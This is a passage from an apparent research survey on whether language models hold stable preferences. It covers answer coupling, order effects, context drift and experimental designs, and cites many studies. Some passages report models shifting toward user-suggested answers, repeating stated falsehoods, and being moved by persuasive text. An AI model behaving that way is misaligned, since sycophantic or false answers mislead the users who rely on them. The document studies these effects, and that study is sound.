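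In this format, a model can switch sharply and still have a gap. If it says "No" whenever it has no ranking, it will refuse throughout the gap and switch at the upper end. To find the lower end, the researcher would have to start the user with the money and the wait instead, and ask whether to hand back the money to avoid waiting. If the model has a single ranking and no bias towards "No", both questions should give the same switching point.

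### Three thousand dollars or a car

Ajayi and colleagues left out cash prizes because the amounts differ only in quantity. That makes cash well suited to a sweetening test, since $3,250 is plainly better than $3,000 and the wording is almost the same. A suitable experiment would reuse the car example, in which GPT-4o always answered "A" at $3,000, and vary the money from $1,000 to $10,000 in steps of $250.

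Economists call a series like this a multiple price list. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) adapts the method to models' choices between safer and riskier bets, asks each question in both orders, and measures risk aversion by where the model switches. Showing the model the whole list and asking where it would switch, as some economists do with people, would be a mistake here because it requires a single switching point even if the model has a gap. Asking which sum is worth exactly as much as the car has the same flaw. Ford and colleagues also found that dollar values from one kind of question often disagree with those from another.

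Two hypothetical models illustrate what the experiment could find. At temperature 0, both choose whichever option comes first, for every sum from $1,750 to $7,000. One is the model from the earlier car example, which has a position pull of 7 and a single ranking in which the car is worth $3,500. The other has a gap over the same range and chooses by position within it.

| Sum of money | Both models at temperature 0 | Log-odds without position: one ranking | Log-odds without position: gap |
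| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,500 | the car in both orders | −8.5 | below zero |
| $2,000 | the first option | −5.6 | 0 |
| $3,000 | the first option | −1.5 | 0 |
| $3,250 | the first option | −0.7 | 0 |
| $3,500 | the first option | 0 | 0 |
| $5,000 | the first option | +3.6 | 0 |
| $7,250 | the money in both orders | +7.3 | above zero |

With an open-weight model, the test takes little compute because the researcher can read the scores from one run of each prompt. Asking about each of the 37 sums in both orders takes 74 prompts, and comparing each sum directly with the next, also in both orders, takes another 72.

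Sampled answers would hardly distinguish these two models, because the position pull would keep the first model's rates around $3,000 close to 0% or 100%. The test is practical only for models with a weaker position pull. With no pull, the same ranking would give rates of about 18% at $3,000 and 32% at $3,250. About 130 calls at each sum would then have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

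To establish a gap, the researcher should estimate how much the log-odds change over the whole level stretch and show that any change is close to zero. Failing to detect a change is not enough, and neither is finding a smaller change than the direct comparisons suggest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an extra $250 should raise the log-odds against the car by exactly the log-odds of choosing $3,250 over $3,000. This will probably fail even for a language model with one ranking, because seeing which of two sums is larger is easier than valuing a car.

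The description should name a particular car, including its age and condition. Otherwise the model may assume a cheap car in some calls and an expensive one in others, and the combined results may show a level stretch even though the model has a clear preference in each case. Round sums may also distort the results, since Cedro and colleagues found that some models suddenly refused payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. Repeating the series with every sum raised by $10 would show whether a dip at $5,000 comes from the round number.

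The researcher should also keep the money at $3,000 and add cash to the car in steps of $250, because a gap should remain after small improvements to either option.

Finally, a second wording would test whether the switching point depends on how the question is phrased. When Cedro and colleagues had the user ask for help in the first person, the price of an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 in GPT-4o and from €11.09 to €6.74 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

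## Whether a model's own earlier answer binds its next one

A sweetening test starts a fresh conversation for every question, so the model's earlier choices can't affect the result. If the model chooses between a parrot and a kayak and then answers a second question in the same conversation, its first answer stays in the context. That answer could act as a precedent that settles only the choices the model's ranking leaves open. It could also simply make the model favour whatever it picked before. Or it could select one of several rankings, which the model then uses for the rest of the conversation.

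### A choice exists only once it is in the text

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two open-weight models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text, and the text determines the model's internal state, so no run could hold a choice specific to that run. When Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, the answers ranged over all ten. When the context included a line stating the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also had the models pick an option by sampling and added the pick to the history, and their later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

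An "A" the model sampled and an "A" the researcher typed therefore have exactly the same effect if the rest of the context is the same. Experiments with inserted answers differ from real conversations mainly because they include answers the model would rarely give and leave out any reasoning that came before a real answer and stayed in the context.

Shkolnikov's models only had to report an earlier choice, but Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same question twice in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city. It then chose again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and in most conditions with advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With the first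 answer visible and no advice, it never changed. But the question was factual, and copying the earlier letter would be enough to produce this result. To learn more, researchers have to follow the first answer with a different question.

### One answer, then a different question

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studies this in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It covers 120 entities in four domains (activities, foods, animals and social groups). Each domain has six yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is physically demanding. Every pair of questions about the same entity appears in both orders, which gives 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

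For each ordered pair, the experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, with one word.
2. The user asks the first question, and Armstrong inserts "Yes" as the model's reply.
3. The user asks the second question, and Armstrong reads the log-odds of "Yes" over "No".
4. Armstrong repeats the conversation with "No" as the first reply and compares the two results.

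If ℓ<sub>yes</sub> and ℓ<sub>no</sub> are the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after an inserted "Yes" and after an inserted "No", the shift is

$$\kappa=\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}}$$

Armstrong defines the coupling as the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after "Yes" to the first, minus the log-odds after "No" to the first. Suppose a model says that chess is a game 73% of the time after "Yes" to the first question and 50% of the time after "No". The log-odds are about 1 and 0, so the coupling is about 1. The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must cause the whole shift. A negative coupling means that "Yes" to the first question makes "Yes" to the second less likely.

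In the median model, changing the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" to the second by 9 percentage points on average. The direction of the shift varied much more than the size:

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Average change in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 71 points |
| Mistral 7B, base | 93% | 15 points |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 9 points |
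| Qwen3 4B, base | 74% | 7 points |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 17 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 19% | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 36% | 6 points |

If models simply repeated the word "Yes", the coupling would be positive for nearly every pair. Qwen3 0.6B and base Mistral, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, showed this pattern. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, which have had that training, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling.

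Consistency can explain some negative couplings, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable, but it can't explain all of them. The questions about social groups ask whether most politicians, for example, are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected, overpaid, and concerned for the public good. Five of the six are favourable, so "Yes" to one of those should make "Yes" to another more likely. Pairs of favourable questions make up two thirds of that domain and about 17% of all pairs. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, only 12% of all pairs had a positive coupling, so at least three in ten of the favourable pairs must have had a negative one. One possible reason is that the model predicts that a survey respondent will give a mixture of answers.

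### One direction with different effects

At every token, a model computes a long list of numbers that it uses in later computations. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the list at the token "No" from the list at the token "Yes". The difference is a direction in the space of possible lists, and Armstrong calls it the question's commitment direction. Averaging these directions over many questions gives one shared direction for each model.

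To test whether the shared direction causes the coupling, Armstrong removed the direction by setting its amount to the average in ordinary text, at each token and in each of a range of layers. Over all pairs, at most 15% of the coupling remained in any model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%. The shared direction also worked across topics, since a version computed without any questions from the domain under test still accounted for nearly all of the effect that a single-layer edit could produce.

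Part of this is unsurprising because the compared conversations always differ by the same two words, so their internal differences are likely to share a component that just records which word came first. Removing the direction also changed answers to questions asked alone. Even with a gentler edit that left the first token untouched, Qwen3 1.7B kept only 60% of its yes/no answers and Qwen3 4B only 66%. In these models, the direction seems to carry some of the general tendency to say yes or no.

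Still, the effect of an answer depended on how the two questions were related. Armstrong measured the similarity of their commitment directions and compared it with the coupling on entities held back from the analysis. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models and tended to be higher in larger ones. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' text and of the model's states before it answered. This result is compatible with a shared "I said yes" signal, because the model can combine that signal with the first question, which is still in the context.

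The response to the signal changed with size, training and instructions. In the base models and the smallest instruction-tuned ones, ten attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between tokens) accounted for the whole coupling. In the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40%. Armstrong also added a fixed amount of the shared direction and recorded which way the answer to each second question moved. In base Mistral, no answers moved towards "No", but after instruction tuning 49% did. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 96% did.

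That last model also reversed when Armstrong changed only the system prompt. Only 12% of pairs had positive coupling when the prompt described a survey respondent, compared with 81% when it described a helpful assistant. Five other models changed less, and the same attention heads stayed important in them. But the reversal means that testing a model under one system prompt can't establish whether it tends to stick with its earlier answers.

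### Clinton, Gore and the QQ equality

Pollsters have long known that one answer affects the next. In September 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, with half of the respondents hearing each name first:

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said yes about Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Said yes about Gore | 60% | 68% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second. But the share of people who gave the two men different answers was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

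Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, applied this regularity to a language model. The QQ (quantum question) equality holds when two answers are equally likely to disagree whichever question comes first. If P<sub>AB</sub> gives the probabilities when question A comes first and P<sub>BA</sub> when B comes first, with the answer to the earlier question written first, the equality is

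$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, no})+P_{AB}(\text{no, yes})=P_{BA}(\text{yes, no})+P_{BA}(\text{no, yes})$$

Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived the QQ equality from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. The equality held closely in 72 datasets from people, mostly national surveys.

Simple repetition satisfies the equality too. Suppose that a share u of people say yes to A when it comes first, and a share v say yes to B when it comes first. With probability r, a person repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Two answers can then differ only if the person doesn't repeat, so the chance of a disagreement in the order AB is

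$$(1-r)\,[u(1-v)+(1-u)v]$$

Swapping u and v gives the chance for the order BA and leaves the formula unchanged, so the equality holds for any u, v and r. Repetition still produces an order effect, because the share of yes answers to B is v when B comes first and ru + (1 − r)v when it comes second.

With r = 0.42, this formula gives 60% for Gore and 58% for Clinton when each is asked about second, close to the poll's 60% and 57%. It also predicts that 29% of people answer differently about the two men, but the poll found 22%. The formula treats a person's independent opinions of Clinton and Gore as unrelated, but people who trust one probably tend to trust the other. Kang proves that if several groups each satisfy the equality, a mixture of them does too, as long as the mixture is the same in both orders. A varied population of people who sometimes repeat their first answer could therefore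 match both results.

A violation is more informative about repetition. If people repeat "yes" with probability r<sub>y</sub> and "no" with probability r<sub>n</sub>, Kang shows that the two chances of disagreement differ by

$$(r_n-r_y)(u-v)$$

With the poll's first-place shares, r<sub>y</sub> = 0.6 and r<sub>n</sub> = 0.2 would produce a difference of about 7 percentage points. But repetition is a poor general explanation of order effects in people, because it implies a larger effect where u and v are further apart, and the survey data show almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04).

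### A pilot with near-certain answers

Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose coupling reversed in Armstrong's study. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed (Tony Blair and Gordon Brown replaced Clinton and Gore), and five were new. Kang recorded the model's probability for each answer to the first question, inserted each of the two answers in turn, and recorded the probabilities for the second question after each. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that follow it gives the probability of every combination.

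In 17 of the 18 pairs, the answers were nearly certain, which Kang defines as a probability above 99% at more than half of the measured points. Telling the model to answer as an average American of the survey year made little difference, with answers to 7 of 8 pairs still nearly certain. When every answer is certain, the chance of disagreement is either 0 or 1 in each order. The equality then holds trivially if the model gives the same answers in both orders, and is violated by the largest possible amount if just one answer reverses.

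The model satisfied the equality, within 2 percentage points, on 5 pairs and violated it on 13. These results depended heavily on the labels. For 13 of the pairs, "A" and "B" stood for the two answers, and Kang tested both ways of assigning them. On the Clinton and Gore pair, swapping the labels changed the difference between the two chances of disagreement from −56 to +92 percentage points. On four pairs, the model satisfied the equality under only one assignment. The pilot therefore can't show whether this model repeats its answers.

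Armstrong's measure works better under saturation because log-odds can keep changing when a probability is already near 100%. For the instruction-tuned models, the second answer was at least 99% certain on its own in about two thirds of the pairs, and removing the shared direction eliminated the coupling there just as well. But when an answer is that certain, a large shift in log-odds may not change what the model says.

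### Whose answer it was

If a model is following precedent, a user's earlier choice should not affect its next answer, because Thornley's policy concerns only options the agent itself turned down. A model that is simply repeating earlier text would copy an answer regardless of who gave it.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. They found the answer each model preferred, then added a line that attributed a different answer to the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often three of the older models then gave the attributed answer a higher probability than their original one.

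| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4o switched 81% of the time when the line began "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13% of the time without "your" and 24% without "Note that". Copying a number from the prompt can't explain these differences, because the number is there in every case.

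The other five models were much less responsive. When told that the answer was their own, they switched 12% (GPT-5.4) to 42% (Qwen 3.7 Max) of the time, and GPT-5.4 switched only 5 points less often when told that the answer came from another AI. The planted answer was one the model had not preferred, and it came in the user's message, so a model may have learned to distrust such claims. The figures therefore don't show that newer models ignore their own earlier choices.

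Wang and Koch also report that between 26% (GPT-4o) and 86% (Qwen 2.5) of the switches persisted after a counterargument, which they describe as path dependence. But the counterargument came in a separate call that repeated the line with the planted answer. The model had no record of having switched, so commitment to its earlier answer can't explain the persistence. The comparison also includes only the dilemmas on which the line had already changed the model's answer.

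Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, compared imposed and chosen actions more directly. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then rated him after being told to ignore the essay. The researchers either ordered it to write a particular essay or said it was free to choose but that one kind would be more useful to them. This is a standard method in research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict.

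The ratings moved towards the essay in both conditions. The gap between the two essay groups was 1.76 standard deviations when the model was ordered to write its essay and 2.32 when it was nominally given a choice. About three quarters of the effect therefore occurred without a choice, which fits a general influence of the text on later ratings. The remaining quarter fits an explanation based on precedent or commitment. Better essays in the choice condition don't seem to explain this quarter, because the difference between conditions remained after Lehr and colleagues controlled for another model's ratings of the essays.

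Jamie Cummins and colleagues replied, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject that explanation and offer new data. Cummins and colleagues' objection has some force against the original experiment, because ordering a model to write an essay and offering it a choice require different wording, and testing one topic with one pair of wordings can't show that the choice itself caused the effect. An essay is also much longer than a one-letter answer, and its arguments could affect the rating by themselves.

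### When an earlier answer selects a ranking

A model that can answer as either a homebody or an adventurer might use its first answer as a clue to which role it should play. If that answer fits the homebody, its later answers in the conversation would too. A mixture of preference rankings may explain why a model chooses inconsistently across separate calls, and this account adds that a conversation tends to stay with one ranking.

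The clearest prediction is that a model's choices will form cycles less often within one conversation than across separate ones. Take the earlier example of three equally likely rankings, in which the parrot beats the kayak, the kayak beats the lamp, and the lamp beats the parrot, each 67% of the time. If the model compares each pair in a separate conversation, it draws a new ranking for each, and its three choices form a cycle a third of the time. If it compares all three pairs in one conversation and the ranking stays fixed, its choices never form a cycle.

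Strong repetition would also prevent cycles. Suppose a model always picks an option it chose before over one it didn't. If it picks the parrot over the kayak and then the kayak over the lamp, it will pick the parrot over the lamp, giving a consistent ranking. The other possible sequences don't produce cycles either. Fewer cycles within a conversation would therefore be evidence against precedent, which leaves the choice among three unranked options open, but wouldn't show whether the model was repeating earlier choices or had selected a ranking.

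Questions about new options better distinguish a model that repeats its earlier answer from one that stays in the persona that gave it. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a conversation as a homebody, who picks a pet over outdoor equipment 90% of the time, or as an adventurer, who does so 20% of the time. It then picks a dog over a tent 55% of the time in a fresh conversation. If it has already picked a parrot over a kayak, the probability that it is using the homebody persona is 82%, and the chance that it picks the dog rises to 77%. If it has picked the kayak, the chance falls to 28%. If the model were only repeating earlier answers, the chance would stay at 55%, because neither the dog nor the tent appeared before.

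If selection is the only influence, the average also stays the same. The model picks the parrot 55% of the time and the kayak 45%, and weighting 77% and 28% by those shares gives 55% again. Repetition would pull the second answer towards the first, as in the Clinton and Gore poll. In 14 of the 18 question pairs in Kang's pilot, changing the order shifted the shares of "yes" by more than 30 percentage points in total across the two questions. Selection alone can't produce that, so something else must affect this model's answers.

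Armstrong's coupling offers another test. If the two answers come from a ranking that the order of the questions doesn't affect, each combination of answers has one probability P, and the coupling is

$$\kappa=\ln\frac{P(\text{yes, yes})\,P(\text{no, no})}{P(\text{yes, no})\,P(\text{no, yes})}$$

If selection explains the coupling, reversing the order of two questions should leave it unchanged, because this only swaps the two terms in the denominator. The coupling may still differ between pairs of questions. The published results are mixed. The similarity of the two questions' commitment directions, which is the same in either order, predicts the coupling well, as selection requires. But the second question's general tendency to respond positively or negatively, whatever the first question was, also predicts the coupling (rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.71). Armstrong asked every pair in both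 orders, so a reanalysis could compare the two orders directly.

The evidence so far favours a general influence of earlier text over precedent, though this influence is more complicated than copying. Armstrong and Kang both asked models for judgments, such as whether chess is a sport, and gave them no options to turn down, so their results can't rule out precedent in choices between outcomes.

### An experiment to separate the three

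The experiment needs choices between outcomes and several kinds of history. These are the predictions that differ most:

| Earlier choice and next question | Repetition | Precedent | Selection of a ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kayak over parrot with $100, then kayak or parrot | towards the kayak | the kayak | towards the kayak |
| Parrot with $100 over kayak, then kayak or parrot | towards the parrot | no effect | towards the parrot |
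| Parrot over kayak, then dog or tent | no effect | no effect | towards the dog |
| The user, not the model, chose the kayak | same effect | no effect | probably a smaller effect |
| The next question has a clear favourite | log-odds still shift | no effect | little effect if the rankings agree |

The first two rows restate the asymmetry that distinguishes precedent from repetition. A model may well show several of these effects at once, so the aim is to estimate the size of each.

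The researcher should begin by asking every question in a fresh conversation, in both orders, and sorting the pairs into close and clear ones. In the portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied, the corrected log-odds averaged 6.1 in size when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, and 1.8 when the two were about equally attractive. A pull of 2 towards an earlier choice would often reverse the model's choice in the close pairs but hardly ever in the clear ones. Someone who looked only at the final choices might then conclude that the earlier answer mattered only in close pairs, as precedent predicts. The log-odds would show that the pull was just as strong in the clear pairs.

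Each first choice should then appear in four versions: the model chose freely, the model followed an instruction, the user chose, or another AI chose. The options and the letter stay the same, but the instruction and the offer need several wordings to meet the objection by Cummins and colleagues. The answer should be a single letter, because a sentence praising parrots could by itself make pets more attractive.

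Letting the model make the first choice creates a well-known problem. A person who chooses an option probably liked it better to begin with, so a later preference for it needn't be a result of choosing. Chen and Risen discussed this in a 2010 paper on how choice both affects and reflects preferences, which is cited in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018). With a model, the researcher can avoid the problem by inserting each possible answer as the model's earlier choice, in separate conversations, for every pair. She can then estimate what would happen in real conversations by weighting the two results by how often the model gives each answer in a fresh conversation.

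A model that answers "A" twice may be repeating the letter rather than the option. Asking the second question both with the same letters and with the letters swapped can separate the two effects. Let c be the effect of having chosen the option before, and a the effect of having used the letter before, both measured in log-odds against the same question in a fresh conversation. The log-odds of choosing the earlier option again rise by c + a if it keeps its letter and by c − a if the letters are swapped. Shifts of 3 and 1 would mean that c is 2 and a is 1. Listing "B" before "A" in half of the second questions also separates the effect of the letter from the effect of its position in the list.

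Each pair of questions takes 128 prompts, to cover two possible first answers, four sources, two orders for each question, two arrangements of the labels and two system prompts. Asking the second question alone takes another 8. A hundred pairs would take 13,600 prompts before any extra wordings, which is feasible with an open-weight model. The second system prompt doubles the number of prompts but is worth including, because with only one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would seem either to stick to its answers or to contradict them, depending on which prompt the researcher used.

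## How the rest of a conversation changes choices

Most of the text in a real conversation is neither a preference question nor an answer to one. Before a model chooses between a parrot and a kayak, the user may have asked it to fix a program, argued with it about politics, or pasted in a book.

Mazeika and colleagues placed software logs before some of their preference questions, and the rankings barely changed. The logs came from a test of program repair, and each contained part of a program, a description of a fault and the model's proposed fix. The researchers also tracked the fitted scores of seven outcomes at ten points as more of the logs appeared, and these changed little too.

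Even if preferences drift little overall, a model's choice between two closely ranked outcomes could still reverse. The trend lines for GPT-4o-mini had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If those are changes per checkpoint, the gap between the outcomes with the lowest and highest slopes changed by about 1.2 over the nine steps, on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. Some of that change would be noise.

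The bigger limitation is that the logs had nothing to do with the options. Earlier text can change a choice in three ways:

- It can supply a new reason, such as a user's cat that hunts birds.
- It can set a pattern for the model to continue, such as a string of answers that all favour outdoor equipment.
- It can change the model's persona, the character in which it answers. After a long talk about loneliness, a model may answer as a sympathetic friend who thinks everyone should have a pet.

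A stable preference shouldn't change because of a pattern of choices or a change of persona, though it may change for a new reason. The logs contained no such pattern and were unlikely to change the persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely a model's internal activity matched that of a typical assistant while another model played the user. The activity stayed in the usual range during coding and writing, but moved well outside it in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness. Asking preference questions at the end of those conversations would be a much harder test of stability than the logs were.

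### Runs of verdicts

Companies use language models to review code and moderate comments, often in one long conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts in such a conversation influence the next one. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 test items alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts on other items. Those earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split, and each condition ran ten times at temperature 1.

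The majority verdict changed in 15.3% of cases, ranging from 6% for meals to 29% for code. Temkit concludes that models follow the prevailing verdict, and that a run of "no" influences them more than a run of "yes". The paper's own scores contradict this for runs of "no", because the rate of "no" averaged 0.113 lower after a mostly negative history than without any history.

| Earlier verdicts | Temkit's average score | Change in the rate of "yes" |
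| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% "no" | −0.113, for "no" | up 11 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101, for "no" | up 10 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053, for "yes" | up 5 points |

Every kind of history made the models more lenient. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed" in all ten calls when the comment appeared alone, but approved it in all ten when it followed ten mostly negative verdicts.

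Imitation can't explain this, but a contrast effect might explain part of it. A rude comment looks mild after a series of threats, and the models became more lenient as the share of bad items in the history rose. But contrast alone should also have made the models stricter after a mostly positive history, and they did not become stricter.

The length of the conversation isn't a good explanation either. On code review, 50 earlier verdicts, evenly split, lowered the rate of "no" by 30 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 in Llama 3.2 3B. Fifty factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, lowered it by only 5 and 18. The earlier verdicts may have shown the models how strict to be, because "ready for use" is a vague standard and Temkit's example verdicts were all correct. If so, the change in their answers would be closer to a response to a new reason than to a failure of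 stable judgment.

Temkit also placed five mostly negative verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-verdict conversation, and the rate of "no" fell by 36 to 39 points each time. The paper takes this to mean that five biased verdicts are enough to cause the drop wherever they appear. But the five seem to have added nothing, because the other 45 were evenly split, and a fully balanced history had lowered the rate by about 38 points on average in the same two models.

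### Refusals that follow refusals

Repetition is more visible in *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which studied three behaviours: refusing a request, agreeing with an answer the user suggests, and stating something false. In three open-weight models, refusal was on average 57 to 59 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after a reply that complied.

Much of that gap probably comes from the requests themselves. Simhi and colleagues arranged them so that each resembled the one before, and a model is likely to refuse a request for help with a weapon whether or not it has just refused a similar one. When they shuffled the requests, most of the carryover disappeared, which could happen whether the carryover came from the requests or from the model's earlier choices.

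They then held the current question fixed in Llama 3.1 8B, using only questions that had followed the behaviour in some conversations and its absence in others. The effect was much smaller:

| Behaviour | How much likelier after the same behaviour, on two sets of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Refusing | 17 and 5 points |
| Agreeing with the user | 20 and 13 points |
| Stating something false | 3 and 3 points |

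Even here, the earlier requests differed. Models usually refuse worse requests than the ones they comply with, and a dangerous request is itself a reason to treat the next one with more caution. An experimenter could remove this problem by using the same earlier request in both conditions, following it with a typed-in refusal in one and a typed-in compliant reply in the other, as Armstrong did with "Yes" and "No".

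Simhi and colleagues also measured the angles between the models' average internal states for different behaviours. The states for refusing and complying were 34 to 67 degrees apart, while those for true and false answers were only 6 to 14 degrees apart. Behaviours with larger angles persisted more (a rank correlation of 0.78), and the researchers suggest that a large angle traps the model in its current behaviour. However, shuffling the requests removed most of the persistence while leaving the angles about the same, so a large angle can't be enough by itself to cause persistence.

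### Arguments and long reading

Arguments can change a model's answers much more. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. Some models answered questions about moral dilemmas and safety, and in between they debated another model or read its attempts to persuade them for ten rounds. Others answered questions about issues such as gun control, and in between they read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did online research. The table shows how many answers changed. The persuasion column covers attempts that relied on relevant facts.

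| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The main comparison has no condition in which a model simply answers the same question twice, so some of these changes may be noise, especially the small ones. The large changes come from debate and persuasion, where the other model supplied new reasons.

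It is harder to tell whether reading changes a model's answers through information or through general influence. Geng and colleagues tried to separate the two by hiding the sentences most relevant to each question. In a smaller test with three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers both after reading the full texts and after reading them with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the broader framing of a text drives the change, not specific information about the topic.

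If so, the model may be imitating the author or taking on the author's persona. But the ten most relevant sentences on their own changed 77% of Grok's answers, so relevant information also seems to be enough to change answers. An 80,000-word text has several thousand sentences, so hiding 200 leaves most of its arguments in place, including general ones about tradition or the role of the state that are relevant to gun control. A better test would use the same author's writing about something unrelated, such as gardening. If the model's answers still moved towards the author's politics, new reasons would be a poor explanation for the change.

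Some influences on a model's choices fade during a conversation. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a first-turn instruction to express a particular value had less and less effect over a 100-turn questionnaire. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that Qwen3 14B strongly favoured either independence or security in its first reply, then moved towards the user's milder position, even without instructions about which value to favour. A preference measured in the first turn may therefore be stronger than the one a user sees later.

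### When the question comes

When people judge a series of facts, they can give extra weight to the first or the last ones, and recent work suggests that which ones depends on whether they update their opinion along the way or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths varied when they asked models for a judgment. Many of the models differed from people in which facts they gave more weight to, and newer models had stronger position biases than older ones.

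A new fact may be a good reason for a model to change its answer, but the answer can also depend on the order in which facts are presented, and this path dependence is usually unjustified. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found four models in which the same piece of evidence moved the stated probability further when it came first among ten items. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a model the same observations in different orders and sometimes got different final estimates, whereas a standard statistical method reached the same estimate every time.

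Order effects may be larger when a model gathers the evidence itself. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), models searched for the answer to a question, and the researchers swapped two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. For nine models, the swap changed how often they adopted the wrong answer by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected no order effect in nine out of ten. But a model that searches may stop before reading everything, so the two conditions also differ in how much evidence the model saw.

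Asking a model for a judgment partway through a conversation also leaves that judgment in the conversation. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) uses a design that can isolate the effect of that earlier judgment. At each stage of a patient's illness, the model receives the same medical information with or without its previous assessment.

### When order is part of the option

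Sometimes order should matter. A holiday that ends with food poisoning may well be worse than one that starts with it, even if the days are otherwise the same.

In a small study posted on a forum, Llama 3.1 70B compared complete conversations and chose which had been "better to go through". Each began with a short writing task and eight turns in which the user scolded the model, followed by one of six endings. The model chose conversations that ended in apology and praise with an average probability of 0.999, compared with 0.082 for those that ended in more scolding.

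The author also rearranged the apology conversations so that the same turns ended in scolding, and Llama preferred the version with the apology last. But when the model rated its state after every turn, the rearranged version had the higher total for two of the three sets of insults (52.8 against 48.4 in one case). The model's choices therefore didn't follow the sum of its ratings. It may have a preference about how a conversation ends, or it may give more weight to the last thing it reads in each transcript.

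These results cover only the 55 of 84 comparisons in which Llama chose the same conversation after the labels were swapped, so they leave out many of the close ones. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence for something like pleasure and pain in language models, describes a larger study that used the same kind of comparison. Across 42 models, the models' choices correlated with their self-reports at 0.47 on average, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

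Another small forum study had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between single tasks and between sequences of two tasks. A sequence's score tended to rise with the sum of its tasks' separate scores. If only the sum counted, the order of the tasks wouldn't matter. Haiku's score for doing nothing was an exception to this pattern. It was lower than the scores of many single tasks but higher than those of sequences made from them, possibly because a second task counts as extra work.

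The study didn't report whether writing a poem and then designing a sea creature scored differently from doing the same tasks in reverse order. A researcher could test this by asking a model to choose between the two sequences and swapping which one is listed first.

### Whether close choices change most

As with a model's own earlier answers, other text in the conversation would mostly change close choices if it shifted the log-odds by a constant amount, and would not change settled choices if it only filled gaps in the model's preferences.

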